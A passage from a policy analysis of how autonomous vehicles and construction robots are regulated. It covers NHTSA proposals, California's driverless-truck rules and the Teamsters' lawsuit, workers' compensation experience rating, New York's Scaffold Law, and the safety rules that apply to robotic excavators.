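### Federal rules for software drivers

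While California was restricting Waymo, NHTSA proposed a change that would make robotaxis easier to build. In June 2026, it proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview carried by Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the vehicles would still have to meet the same performance requirements. The agency also wants to remove or amend rules on mirrors. Federal standards don't require a steering wheel, but some refer to one indirectly.

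The change would help Tesla, whose Cybercab is a robotaxi designed without the usual controls. A maker would no longer need an exemption from the pedal rule, and so would avoid the exemption's limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. If the car stops in the same distance, there is little safety argument for keeping a pedal that nobody will press.

Under Morrison's other, more ambitious plan, NHTSA intends to identify the driving skills, or "behavioral competencies", that an automated vehicle must have and to write tests for them. This would be the first federal vehicle standard to cover how a vehicle is driven. The agency will begin by asking the public and the industry for comments, and it hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

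Morrison wants objective tests so that manufacturers can know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. Self-certification requires that certainty, but road conditions vary too much to provide it. A car could stop correctly for a standard row of cones and still drive into a closure with an unusual layout. Waymo attributed its latest closed-lane recall to unusual circumstances, and most of a good system's remaining failures will probably also occur in unusual circumstances. A federal test could set a useful minimum, but it can't replace a regulator that monitors the cars after they pass.

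Morrison also told companies in July to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews, and planned meetings with developers about it. California's more specific rules already require a company to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes when emergency officials mark it as closed.

### Machine errors and human errors

Supporters of robotaxis can fairly complain that regulators don't treat human drivers this way. Crashes in work zones kill close to 900 people a year in the United States, and almost all of them involve human drivers. A person who drives into a closed lane may get a ticket, but nobody proposes banning all other licensed drivers from freeways. In its public statement on Waymo, the DMV doesn't say how often human drivers make the same mistake.

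Stopping a service that is safer than human drivers also leads to crashes, though no one will trace them to the regulator. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week. If those trips average five miles and every passenger switched to a human-driven car, Waymo's own figures imply about eight more injury crashes a week. The real number would be lower, because some passengers would take a train or stay at home. Even so, the estimate is a strong argument against suspending a whole fleet over a problem that occurs only on some roads.

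One software fault can repeat across a fleet, and a regulator can prevent all the resulting errors with one order. Suppose 4,000 cars each meet one closed lane a month and misread one in a hundred. They will enter 40 work zones a month until somebody fixes the software. Construction workers would face the same danger from 40 mistakes by 40 different drivers, but a regulator has no comparable way to prevent those.

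The same feature is a reason to let the cars return to the road quickly, since one good update can correct all of them, unlike a ticket, which corrects at most one driver. But the regulator has to know that the update is good. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering work zones after the company deployed fixes, so the DMV was right to ask for evidence as well as another update.

Neither order clearly punished a machine for an ordinary human mistake. Cruise lost its permits partly for what its employees failed to tell officials, and regulators can also order a trucking company with human drivers off the road. The Waymo order was stricter than anything an individual driver would face, but it left the cars on city streets, where the evidence that they are safer than people is strong. That evidence doesn't cover freeways, so it can't show that the cars the DMV banned from freeways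 were safer there than human drivers.

The complaint is stronger if the restriction lasts long after Waymo has a working remedy. Trips that would have used a freeway now take longer and pass more intersections and pedestrians. Waymo can tolerate this because most of its business is in cities. California began to allow driverless trucks under its April rules, and a similar order against a long-haul operator of those trucks would stop nearly all of its business.

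## Driverless trucks and the demand for a human in the cab

California barred Waymo from freeways because of what its cars had done there. A law can also ban driverless vehicles, or require a person inside them, before anything has gone wrong. The International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, has sought both kinds of law, so far with little success. Meanwhile, driverless trucks have begun to carry freight, mostly in Texas.

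### Where driverless trucks run

The information about the services below comes from Jenkins's *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) and The Next Web's *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road* (2026).

| Company | Driverless freight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Highway routes from Dallas or Fort Worth to Houston, El Paso, Laredo, Oklahoma City and Phoenix |
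| Kodiak | Sand for oil fields in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico |
| Gatik | Box trucks for PepsiCo, Walmart and Tyson Foods, in states including Arizona, Arkansas and Texas |
| Einride | Short trips in Marysville, Ohio |

Aurora is the furthest along on highways. It had driven 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026 (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). Aurora expected to have 200 driverless trucks running by the end of the year, and the freight company Hirschbach has ordered 500 (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Volvo plans to start a driverless service with Aurora's system in early 2027. Kodiak was still preparing its first driverless highway service in late October.

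The Bureau of Labor Statistics' death counts and rates imply that the United States has about 3.7 million full-time truck drivers and driver/sales workers. If each of Aurora's 200 trucks did the work of three people, they would replace only about one driver in 6,000.

Some trucks described as driverless have still had a person in the cab. In May 2025, weeks after its first driverless runs, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat because Paccar, which built the trucks, asked it to. The observer didn't drive, and no law required one. A manufacturer's caution can therefore keep a person in the cab even when the law doesn't, at least for a while.

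### California's new rules for heavy trucks

Until April 2026, California barred automated vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds from its public roads. It was the only state to prohibit large self-driving vehicles, partly because unions objected to losing jobs, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Aurora and Kodiak, both based in California, had to develop their trucks elsewhere.

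The DMV lifted the ban on April 28. Truck companies now go through the same testing stages as robotaxi companies, first with a safety driver and then without one, but must cover 500,000 miles in each stage instead of 50,000. At least 200,000 of the million miles must be in California, according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026). Test trucks can't use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations. A company needs a modified permit to change certain features of its operation, such as the days its trucks run, and this can mean more test miles and paperwork.

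Even 500,000 miles without a reportable crash is weak evidence that driverless trucks are safer than ordinary ones. Trucks in the IIHS study of collision avoidance systems had about one reportable crash per million miles, so an ordinary fleet would go that far without one about 60 percent of the time.

The mileage requirement may not delay companies much. Crowell's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load* (2025) describes a proposed version of the rules that would let a company drive up to 400,000 miles of each stage in other states. If Aurora can count its Texas miles, it may need only 100,000 miles in California for each stage. Five trucks driving the average annual distance for an American truck would cover that distance in about 12 weeks.

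The DMV's review could take much longer, and the department has a lot of discretion. Before approving a commercial service, it must be satisfied that the trucks don't pose an "unreasonable risk", a term Covington notes the rules don't define. If the DMV wanted to keep drivers in their cabs, it could ask for more evidence rather than ban driverless trucks.

By August, Aurora, Kodiak, Gatik and Plus had permits for the first stage. Every truck they test under those permits has a paid driver aboard.

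### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued the DMV and other state agencies in Alameda County on August 5, 2026, over how the DMV wrote its rules for driverless trucks. Under California law, an agency that proposes a "major regulation", one with an economic impact of more than $50 million in the first year, must first prepare a detailed assessment of its effects. The DMV skipped that assessment because it estimated that the rules would cost $5.8 million. In a statement, the union called this a "shortcut process" for minor changes and said it kept the public from learning how driverless trucks would affect jobs.

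The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, and almost $576 million with indirect costs included, according to Riquelmy in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*. Actual costs could be eight times the DMV's figure and still fall under the threshold, or one-fifth of the union's direct figure and still exceed it.

The union and the DMV are mostly counting different things. The union includes the money that truck companies will invest in California in buildings, trucks, technicians and test drivers, which it says the DMV left out. If the court counts this investment, the four companies with permits would need to spend only about $12.5 million each to reach $50 million. If the court counts only the cost of complying with the rules, the DMV will probably win.

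The union's most alarming claim, that driverless trucks could "eventually" eliminate more than 200,000 jobs, barely matters under a test that covers one year. The test does count spending, including wages for newly hired test drivers.

The DMV and the state's finance department declined to comment on the suit. *Organized labor takes aim at California's driverless truck rules*, a commentary from the free-market Reason Foundation, says the DMV argued while writing the rules that the industry would grow slowly at first. The long testing stages support that argument. The commentary also says the union offers no way to quantify the rules' first-year effects, but the complaint contains dollar estimates, whatever their quality.

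#### A lawsuit without an accident

The Teamsters want the court to cancel the rules, stop the DMV from enforcing them and declare that the DMV should have done the full assessment. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Benavides*, they aren't asking for damages and don't need to prove a defect or an injury. A company insured against damages still can't operate without a permit.

The union could win or lose regardless of how safe the trucks are, because the case is about whether the DMV followed the right procedure. Even if the union wins, the DMV could carry out the assessment and adopt the same rules again.

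A complete win for the union, canceling all of the April rules, could also weaken the oversight of robotaxis, whose dangers the union cites in its statement. The rules cover cars as well as trucks, and they spelled out the DMV's power to restrict part of a robotaxi service, as it did with Waymo in November. The court could avoid this by canceling only the parts about trucks.

The case is still pending, and FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules* reports that permit applications are moving ahead in the meantime.

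#### A new governor

The November election may matter more than the lawsuit. Xavier Becerra promised to reverse the truck rules if elected governor, and CBS News projected that he had won. Before the election, Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (2026) pointed out that even a short delay could help the union, because a new administration might drop the rules.

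Reversing the rules properly would take time. Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specializes in automated vehicles, said in FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* that opponents would have to explain what is wrong with rules that took at least eight years to produce. California's requirement for an economic assessment also applies to repeals. If the union is right that the rules are worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, the DMV would need to do the same study before withdrawing them. Keeping the rules and approving permits slowly would be easier for Becerra's DMV.

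### Bills to require a human operator

Unions have also asked legislatures to require a person in every heavy automated truck. None of these bills became law.

| State | Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2023 | Human safety driver for at least five years | Passed, then vetoed |
| California | 2024 | Human operator in heavy automated vehicles | Passed, then vetoed |
| Colorado | 2025 and 2026 | Human driver | Passed and vetoed twice |
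| Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas | 2025 | Human driver | Failed |
| Alaska | 2026 | Human driver | Passed the House unanimously, stalled in the Senate |
| Iowa | 2026 | Human driver for hazardous loads | Failed |

Legislatures in California and Colorado passed the bills, but Democratic governors vetoed them. California's Gavin Newsom wrote in 2023 that existing regulation was sufficient and the bill was "not needed at this time" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV*, 2023). Colorado's Jared Polis said that this year's bill could keep the state from innovations that would improve safety. A similar bill in California would now go to Becerra, who wrote in March that "Trucks still need drivers."

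Lockridge (2024) writes in *California Autonomous Truck Ban Vetoed by Governor* that the 2024 bill would have "effectively banned" automated trucks. The economics support that description. A truck with an operator can still drive itself, but a company that has to pay someone to sit in the cab loses most of the reason to buy the software. Jenkins cites a University of Illinois estimate that driverless trucks could cut transportation costs by 35 percent. In ATRI's figures for 2023, drivers' wages made up about 34 percent of the $2.27 per-mile cost of running a truck.

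Requiring a human operator in the cab could also prevent the truck from running around the clock. The trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, or nearly 17 hours at 60 mph. If the operator had to follow the 11-hour driving limit and take the usual 10-hour break, the trip would take about 27 hours.

Congress may take the decision away from the states. Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, has proposed preempting state laws that require a driver in commercial vehicles. Parts of his plan went into the BUILD America 250 Act, a transportation funding bill that a House committee approved, Jenkins reports. If the final law included preemption, a human-operator bill signed by Becerra could have little effect on trucks that cross state lines.

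### Who puts out the warning triangles?

A rule can require a person without mentioning jobs. Under federal rules, the driver of a truck that stops on a highway must put out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the devices go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck, and a truck with no one aboard can't place them.

In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which then had its own trucking project, asked the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration to let them use flashing beacons on the cab instead of placing warning devices on the road around a stopped truck. The agency can grant an exemption if the alternative is likely to be at least as safe. It refused in December 2024 because it decided the companies hadn't shown this, and Aurora sued. In October 2025 the agency gave Aurora a temporary waiver that allowed the beacons.

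Both sides have a reasonable safety argument. A beacon starts working at once, and nobody has to walk along the shoulder of an interstate to set it up. But a triangle 200 feet back warns drivers sooner, especially if a hill or a curve hides the truck.

Without a waiver, a company could comply by keeping crews along its routes. A crew that left immediately and drove at 60 mph could reach a truck 10 miles away in ten minutes, so the 240 miles between Dallas and Houston would need at least 12 crews on duty at any one time. That would be far too expensive for a few trucks but affordable for thousands, so the rule favors large operators and makes it hard to start small.

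### Would a human in the cab make trucks safer?

The Teamsters argue that the dangers of robotaxis are greater with driverless trucks, which are "up to 16 times heavier". The figure is about right for a fully loaded 80,000-pound truck and a 5,000-pound car, but a truck with a human driver weighs just as much. Weight is a good reason to want strong evidence before letting software drive, though it doesn't show that the software drives worse than a person.

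The union has a stronger argument when it complains that companies "still won't fully disclose safety data", as quoted in Overdrive's *Teamsters vow fight after California clears road for autonomous trucks* (2026). Driverless trucks have still covered too few miles to show whether they are safer. The union also cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human operator, though polls measure public worry rather than risk.

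It is unclear how much an operator would help. A person could put out warning triangles, talk to police and take over after some failures. But someone who watches a machine drive for hours may stop paying attention, as the operator in Tempe did, and then take the blame when it fails. The operator can also get hurt. At the national death rate for truck drivers, about 50 people a year would die in the 200,000 California jobs that the union wants to protect. Automation might lower that rate, but some risk would remain as long as an operator rode in the cab.

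The industry's best safety argument is that software doesn't get drowsy, whereas many truckers exceed the legal limit on driving hours. Its claims about human error are weaker, because an automated truck replaces only one of the drivers in a collision. The Reason Foundation says that automated vehicles could eliminate the nine in ten crashes that human error causes, and the federal survey cited earlier did find that drivers were the primary cause of about that share. But suppose human error causes 90 of 100 crashes between trucks and cars, and the trucker is at fault in 40 of those. A perfect automated truck would prevent those 40, plus any of the other 50 that it could avoid, but real software will also make errors of its own.

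### How many jobs?

Estimates of how many truckers work in California vary enormously.

| Source | California drivers |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | More than 130,000 truck drivers |
| Teamsters' lawsuit | More than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers |
| Lawsuit, with the self-employed | 400,000 or more |
| A Teamsters official in 2023 | 500,000 commercial truck drivers |

The first figure comes from Hoodline (2026), the third from Engadget and the last from Fortune (2023). The sources count different groups of drivers, which explains some of the difference. Oddly, though, the union's figure for employed semi-truck drivers is higher than the newspaper's figure for all truck drivers.

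Whichever number is right, it measures the size of the workforce, not future job losses. Aurora's trucks mostly drive long highway routes, and one of its customers, Value Truck, plans to move its own drivers to local freight. Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, was aiming for a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by October. At that rate, eliminating 200,000 jobs would take 67 years, even if every truck went to California and replaced three drivers. Production would have to grow a great deal for the union's fear to come true within a working lifetime, but it might grow that much. The DMV's claim that the rules would eliminate no jobs is believable for the first year, when test trucks still need drivers, but not in the long term.

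Trucking companies answer that they can't find enough drivers anyway. William Hall, who owns a trucking company at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 News that the biggest problem is "finding drivers, it's keeping drivers". Trouble keeping drivers suggests bad pay or hours, which a company could improve. The influx of inexperienced truckers in the early 2020s is also hard to reconcile with a permanent shortage.

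High turnover could still soften the effect of automation. If 10 percent of 200,000 drivers left the job each year, companies would have 20,000 positions to fill and could automate several thousand of them without firing anyone. People who might have become truckers would lose out, and they have no union to sue on their behalf.

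## Construction sites: injury law and the use of robots

Most people hurt on construction sites are workers, and workers' compensation usually limits what their employer owes. A contractor therefore generally saves less than a freight company does by preventing an injury. Its savings depend largely on how insurers price compensation cover.

### How past injuries change the premium

Insurers start with a rate per $100 of wages for each kind of work. NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide from the organization that calculates employers' ratings in most states, describes a company that pays roofers $200,000 a year and office staff $70,000. At $63.17 per $100 for roofers and $0.75 for office staff, its premium comes to $126,865. The insurer then multiplies the premium by the company's experience modification, or mod, which compares its past claims with those of similar employers. An average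 record gives a mod of 1.00. A mod of 1.25 would raise this company's premium to $158,581.

To calculate the mod, NCCI splits each claim in two. The primary part is the first $18,000 (the usual split point in the guide's 2021 edition), and it counts in full. The rest is the excess part, and only a fraction *W* of it counts. *W* is larger for bigger employers.

mod = (*A*ₚ + *W* × *A*ₑ + *S*) / (*E*ₚ + *W* × *E*ₑ + *S*)

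*A* is the employer's actual claims over about three years, *E* is the claims NCCI would expect given the employer's payroll and type of work, and the small letters mark the primary and excess parts. *S* is a stabilizing amount that keeps one claim from moving the mod too far.

One employer in the guide has expected claims of $56,172 primary and $120,018 excess, a *W* of 0.14 and an *S* of $150,615, so the denominator is $223,590. Its actual claims give it a mod of 1.00. The guide's example caps any single claim at $250,000, so a fall that costs $500,000 would add $18,000 of primary claims and 14 percent of $232,000 in excess claims to the numerator, or $50,480 in all. The mod would rise to 1.23. If the premium was $100,000 a year, the employer would pay about $23,000 more in each of three years, or about $68,000 in total.

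Ten injuries that cost $5,000 each would add $50,000 and have almost the same effect, provided the workers lost wages, because the formula discounts claims for medical bills alone by 70 percent. NCCI deliberately gives frequency more weight because how badly an accident turns out depends a good deal on luck. But this means that a contractor who buys a machine that prevents one crippling fall earns about the same discount as one whose machine prevents ten minor injuries.

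Small firms have even less to gain. The table compares NCCI's employer with an invented small firm that has expected claims of $6,000 primary and $14,000 excess, a *W* of 0.05 and an *S* of $33,300.

| | NCCI's employer | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium before the mod (assumed) | $100,000 | $12,000 |
| Mod after three years with no claims | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Yearly saving from that record | $33,000 | $2,000 |
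| Rise in the mod after a $500,000 fall | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Extra premium over three years | $68,000 | $27,000 |

The fall raises the small firm's premium by a much larger percentage, which its owner may find very unfair. But the small firm pays back only about 5 percent of the injury's cost, while the larger one pays back about 14 percent. A perfect record saves the small firm $2,000 a year, which is not enough to buy a robot. The smallest employers have no mod at all, because their premiums fall below the state's threshold. SAIF's *How does NCCI plan to accomplish performance improvement?* describes a later NCCI plan that lowers the cap on large claims in every state and, other things being equal, gives even less weight to small firms' own records.

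The discount also arrives late. If a contractor whose policy renews each January buys a safer machine at the start of 2027, that year's claims first affect its mod in 2029. The last claims from before the purchase drop out in 2031.

Replacing a worker saves money much sooner than making the job safer, because the premium depends on wages. At the rate in NCCI's example, a roofer who earns $50,000 adds $31,585 to the premium. A better harness might eventually lower the mod, but the employer still pays a premium on the roofer's wages. A machine that does the roofer's job eliminates both the wages and the premium on them. Compensation insurance therefore gives employers a stronger reason to replace people in dangerous trades than to protect them. This incentive weakens as rates fall, and Florida's overall rates have dropped by 85 percent since 2003 (Insurance Journal, 2025).

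### Whom an injured worker can sue

Workers' compensation usually protects only the injured worker's own employer from lawsuits. A building site may have dozens of employers, so an injured worker can often sue the site's owner, the general contractor, another subcontractor or the maker of a machine, but normally has to prove carelessness or a defect. Simpson (2026), in *General Contractor Found Not Liable for Subcontractor Employee's Injury*, reports an August ruling that a general contractor with little or no control over the work was not liable to a subcontractor's employee.

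Replacing a human operator with a robot gives an injured worker another party to sue. Suppose an excavator hits a laborer who works for the same contractor as its operator. Workers' compensation pays $300,000 for an injury that a jury would have valued at $1.5 million. With a human operator, the laborer collects only the $300,000. If software was controlling the excavator, the laborer can also sue the software's maker. If the suit succeeds, the maker pays $1.5 million, and the compensation insurer recovers its $300,000 from that award. If every such suit succeeded, the software would have to injure fewer than a fifth as many people as human operators do for total payments to fall.

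The contractor benefits because the recovery improves its claims record. But the maker can raise its price or contractually require the contractor to cover such claims, which would take away much of the protection that compensation law gives the contractor. If the human operator had worked for a different subcontractor, the laborer could already have sued that firm for the operator's carelessness, so replacing the operator with a robot would change less.

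### New York's scaffold law

New York has a separate rule for falls in section 240(1) of its Labor Law, which dates from 1885. It requires owners and contractors to provide scaffolds, ladders, hoists, ropes and similar devices that give "proper protection" to people who build, demolish, repair, alter, paint or clean a structure. The section also covers workers hit by falling objects. Owners of one- and two-family homes are exempt unless they direct the work.

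Under New York's Scaffold Law, an injured worker must show that the protection was missing or inadequate and that this caused the injury. Liability is then effectively absolute, even for an owner who did nothing wrong, as the New York Real Estate Journal explains. *Supporters, opponents of New York's Scaffold Law gear up for battle* (Brodsky, 2026) slightly overstates the law by describing owners and contractors as responsible for all falls on construction sites.

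The worker's own carelessness rarely helps the defense because the jury can't divide the fault. Suppose a worker falls from an unsecured ladder, suffers a $2 million loss and was 60 percent to blame. A comparative-negligence rule would reduce the award by the worker's share of the fault, to $800,000, but under the scaffold law the worker recovers the full $2 million. The owner avoids liability only if the worker's conduct was the sole cause of the accident. In *Blake v. Neighborhood Housing Services* (2003), New York's highest court ruled against a man whose extension ladder had slid down under him. The jury had found nothing wrong with the ladder, and he couldn't say whether he had locked its clips.

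In March 2020, Jose Briones fell several feet from the base of a water tank in the Bronx while working for a subcontractor. He says he wasn't wearing a harness. *‘I Would Have Never Opened the Door’* (Khafagy, 2026) describes a video Briones recorded in which two men offer him $100,000 not to sue. One of them says a lawsuit would make it harder for the company to renew its insurance. Under most states' rules, working without a harness could have reduced Briones's award, but under the scaffold law it matters more whether anyone had given him one.

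#### What the law costs

Insurance accounts for 12 cents of every dollar spent on developing affordable housing in New York, compared with 3 to 4 cents in New Jersey, according to the New York Fed (2026), which attributes the cost primarily to the scaffold law. HR&Advisors' *Building Trades Employers’ Association (BTEA) releases “Scaffold Law” Economic Impact Study* (2026) puts New York premiums at 200 to 500 percent above those in comparable states, or three to six times as high. The employers' association paid for the study, and the study's data are private. In the Fed's figures, insurance's share of spending is three to four times as high in New York as in New Jersey, which is near the low end of the study's range.

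The law probably explains much of this gap, but not all of it. The owner of a waterproofing company told the trade magazine ENR that his yearly liability premium had risen from $300,000 to $2 million within two years. The law did not change in that time, and ENR's *Immigrants, Accidents and Lawsuit Loans* points to more claims and larger jury awards. Alan Gray's *What Makes New York Construction Litigation Different* notes that no comparable public dataset covers premiums, settlements and paid losses, so outsiders can't separate these causes.

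Supporters of Scaffold Law reform say it could cut construction costs by up to 10 percent, according to ConstructConnect's *Scaffold Law Reform Sought by NY Coalition to Cut Costs, Boost Construction*. That looks too high, since on the Fed's figures, closing the entire gap with New Jersey would save 8 or 9 percent.

#### Does it make workers safer?

There is no good evidence on whether Labor Law 240 increases or reduces injuries. Hattery, Geddes and Kay (2014), in *The Costs of Labor Law 240*, concluded that it increases them, and Claims Journal reports their estimate as 677 extra accidents a year. In theory, workers might take less care if carelessness can't reduce their awards. But workers who fall still suffer the injury, and the law also gives owners a strong reason to supply better equipment.

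The study's method compares how injuries change in a place that adopts or drops a law with how they change elsewhere. Insurance Journal's *Study Suggesting N.Y. Scaffold Law Causes Injuries Misuses Statistical Techniques* (2014) reports a Cornell economist's basic objection that the scaffold law didn't change during the period studied, so there was no before and after to compare. This is a more serious criticism than the one about funding. A group seeking to change the law paid $82,800 for the research, according to NYCOSH (2014), a worker-safety organization that defends the law. A better test would look at a state that repealed a similar law, as Illinois did in 1995.

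#### Repeal or a share of the blame

A bill before the New York State Assembly (2026) would repeal section 240(1), along with section 241, which covers other construction hazards. Brodsky reports that the bill never left committee and that its sponsor plans to reintroduce it. Governor Kathy Hochul, who won reelection in November, has not announced a proposal and will set out her agenda in January.

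The best argument for the law is that owners and general contractors set the budget and schedule, while a laborer who complains about a bad ladder may not be hired again. Opponents' best argument is that an owner can have to pay all the damages for an accident that the worker mostly caused. They also allege widespread fraud. Three contractors and an insurer have filed racketeering suits alleging staged or exaggerated injuries, but Khafagy found little proof of large-scale fraud, though he couldn't rule it out.

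Letting juries take the worker's fault into account would answer the second argument while keeping the duty to supply safe equipment, so outright repeal is not needed to address it. Courts applying comparative negligence would still have to be realistic about how much choice a worker had.

#### Machines instead of people at height

According to the Fed's figures, insurance for a $10 million housing project costs about $1.2 million in New York and $300,000 to $400,000 in New Jersey. A developer that could use machines for all work at height, and persuade an insurer that this removed the risk, might save several hundred thousand dollars, a far stronger incentive than a discount on workers' compensation insurance.

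Even so, it is hard to find a contractor that has replaced workers at height with machines because of the scaffold law. Much of the work that leads to claims, such as chipping out old mortar and sealing roofs, is irregular and varies between buildings. Workers also have to install and maintain a machine on a façade, and the law fully protects them. It gives the same protection to a worker below if the machine drops a brick. An insurer that prices the whole project may offer no discount for automating one task.

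### The machines now on site

The best-funded construction robots work on the ground. In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics, founded by former Waymo engineers, announced that its excavators were digging with nobody in the cab. A site manager sets the plan, and the machine stops if a person or an object comes too close, according to Construction Dive's *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (2026). If it gets stuck, it contacts a person for help. Bedrock describes its system as a same-day retrofit, but *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that the company was so far supplying only new machines that it had fitted out at its headquarters. *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers* (Dina, 2026) lists customers in states including Minnesota, Florida and Virginia.

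Other machines take over smaller tasks. Construction Dive's *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (2026) mentions Dusty Robotics, whose small robot marks layouts on site, and Canvas, whose robot helps with drywall. Gravis Robotics, a Swiss rival to Bedrock, told Fortune (2025) that its system reduces risky tasks such as surveying and marking out work areas.

| Machine | Task it takes over | Reported scale | Injury evidence |
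|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock excavators | Rough digging, moving earth, preparing foundations | Three first sites in Texas and Nevada | No published rate |
| Gravis excavators and loaders | Digging, surveying, marking out | $200 million raised in August 2026 | Maker's claim |
| Built Robotics excavators | Trenching | Solar projects in Texas | No published rate |
| Layout, drilling and drywall robots | Repetitive work, often kneeling or overhead | Contractors use them, but totals are unclear | No published rate |
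| Construction Robotics' bricklaying and lifting machines | Laying bricks, lifting up to 135 pounds | 165 sites in three countries by 2019 | Maker's claim of less strain |

BuiltWorlds, a research firm, found that the use of robots among the contractors it surveyed grew 45 percent in a year, Construction Dive reports. Without the starting level, the growth rate doesn't show how common robots are. The share of contractors using them could have risen from 10 to 14.5 percent, or from 40 to 58 percent.

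A driverless excavator protects its operator by taking them out of the cab. But equipment operators die at about a quarter of the rate for roofers, and the machine would prevent few of the falls that kill so many construction workers. It might save people on foot, because its sensors cover all sides, including an operator's blind spots.

Proving that driverless excavators are safer will take a long time. Equipment operators die at work once every 17 million hours. If human-operated excavators kill people on foot at about the same rate, driverless ones would need about 51 million hours without a death to show this, by the formula used earlier for robotaxis. A thousand machines working 2,000 hours a year each would take more than 25 years. Makers could provide useful evidence much sooner by publishing injuries, near misses and emergency stops per hour.

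The drywall, drilling and layout robots probably prevent strained backs, knees and shoulders more often than deaths. Such strains are frequent and fairly cheap, and injuries of that kind weigh heavily in the experience rating, so a large contractor might get a better return on these robots than their modest effect on deaths would suggest.

### Safety rules for machines near people

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates most American workplaces other than mines, has no standard specifically for robots, so it applies its general construction rules. Earthmoving machines that reverse with an obstructed view need an alarm or a person giving signals, nobody may stand under a load that digging equipment is moving, and only qualified employees may operate machinery. These rules are written for machines with an operator, but the operator of a driverless excavator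 could be the site manager who sets the plan or the remote employee who rescues the machine when it gets stuck.

OSHA can use the general duty clause when no specific rule applies. The clause requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. The agency has to show that the industry knew of the hazard and had a feasible way to reduce it. On a shared site, OSHA can cite the general contractor as well as the subcontractor whose employees were in danger.

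Voluntary standards can help OSHA prove both points. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, came out in a new edition in 2025, and the United States adopted it as R15.06-2025. It covers robot arms, including arms on mobile bases, and the workspace around them, so it fits a drywall robot fairly well but a driverless excavator badly. A separate standard, ISO 17757, covers autonomous earthmoving and mining machines.

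One method in the robot standards keeps a minimum distance between person and machine. The distance must cover how far both can move before the machine stops. For example, a person might walk toward an excavator at 5.2 feet per second while its bucket swings toward them at 6 feet per second. If the machine needs half a second to react and another 1.5 seconds to stop, the person covers 10.4 feet. The bucket covers 3 feet before braking starts and about 4.5 feet during braking, so the minimum distance is about 18 feet, plus a margin for sensor error. If dust adds half a second to the reaction time, the distance grows to more than 23 feet.

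Laborers often work close to excavators, so a robotic excavator that stops whenever someone is too near will stop constantly. A contractor can accept the stops or keep people out of the area. Keeping them out is safer and lets the machine work faster, but the contractor may then need another way to do the laborers' work.

### What else slows robots down

Liability doesn't appear to be the main obstacle to construction robots, or the main reason to buy them. Sundt Construction, one of Bedrock's first customers, cites predictable schedules and freeing skilled operators for harder work. Its director of innovation told ENR that the digging was much the same task 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Large, remote sites like Sundt's suit robots because skilled operators are scarce there and the machines have fewer people to avoid.

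Most construction sites are difficult places to use robots. A factory robot can repeat one movement for years, but on a building site, a floor that was clear yesterday may hold a stack of pipe today. Robots also need accurate digital plans, and many contractors keep poor records. Abolishing injury lawsuits would not solve either problem.

Dividing work among contractors discourages the use of robots, and liability makes this worse. The subcontractor pays for the robot, but in New York much of the saving on fall claims may go to the owner and the general contractor. An owner could solve this by buying one insurance policy for the whole project and paying subcontractors to use safer machines. Otherwise the subcontractor has to justify the purchase by its own savings. At a 4% profit margin, it needs $2.5 million of work to earn the price of a $100,000 machine. Daniel Ahmoye of the consulting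 firm McKinsey expects firms that specialize in one trade, or that run entire projects, to adopt robots more easily than the companies in between.

Union agreements can require a member to operate or attend a machine, which reduces the saving on wages. But unions don't always resist automation. Fortune (2019) reported that the bricklayers' union had begun training its members to use Construction Robotics' machines, even though the union's training director acknowledged that the bricklaying robot could replace them.

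## Safety duties that remove workers from danger

In Britain and Australia, an employer can break the law by sending a worker up a ladder when it was reasonably practicable to do the job from the ground, even if the ladder is sound, the worker is trained and nobody falls. This duty limits human work more directly than the argument that using a human driver is negligent, because it is already law and a regulator can enforce it before anyone gets hurt.

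### The hierarchy of controls

Safety professionals rank protective measures in a hierarchy of controls, which puts measures that remove a danger first and those that rely on workers to protect themselves last. Safe Work Australia's *Model Work Health and Safety Regulations* (2024) make following this ranking a legal duty. An employer must "eliminate risks to health and safety so far as is reasonably practicable", and may use lower-ranked measures only for the risk that remains.

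| Control | Example for a roof inspection |
|---|---|
| Elimination | Photograph the roof with a drone, so nobody climbs |
| Substitution | Use a lifting platform instead of a ladder |
| Isolation | Put barriers around fragile skylights |
| Engineering | Install guardrails |
| Administrative | Train workers and forbid climbing in high wind |
| Protective equipment | Give the worker a harness |

The regulations rank substitution, isolation and engineering controls equally, so an employer can choose among them. An employer may lawfully use harnesses only for the risk that remains after the higher-ranked measures.

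Employers can eliminate a hazard without using a robot. For example, a builder can assemble a roof frame on the ground and lift it into place with a crane, which removes much of the danger without replacing the workers.

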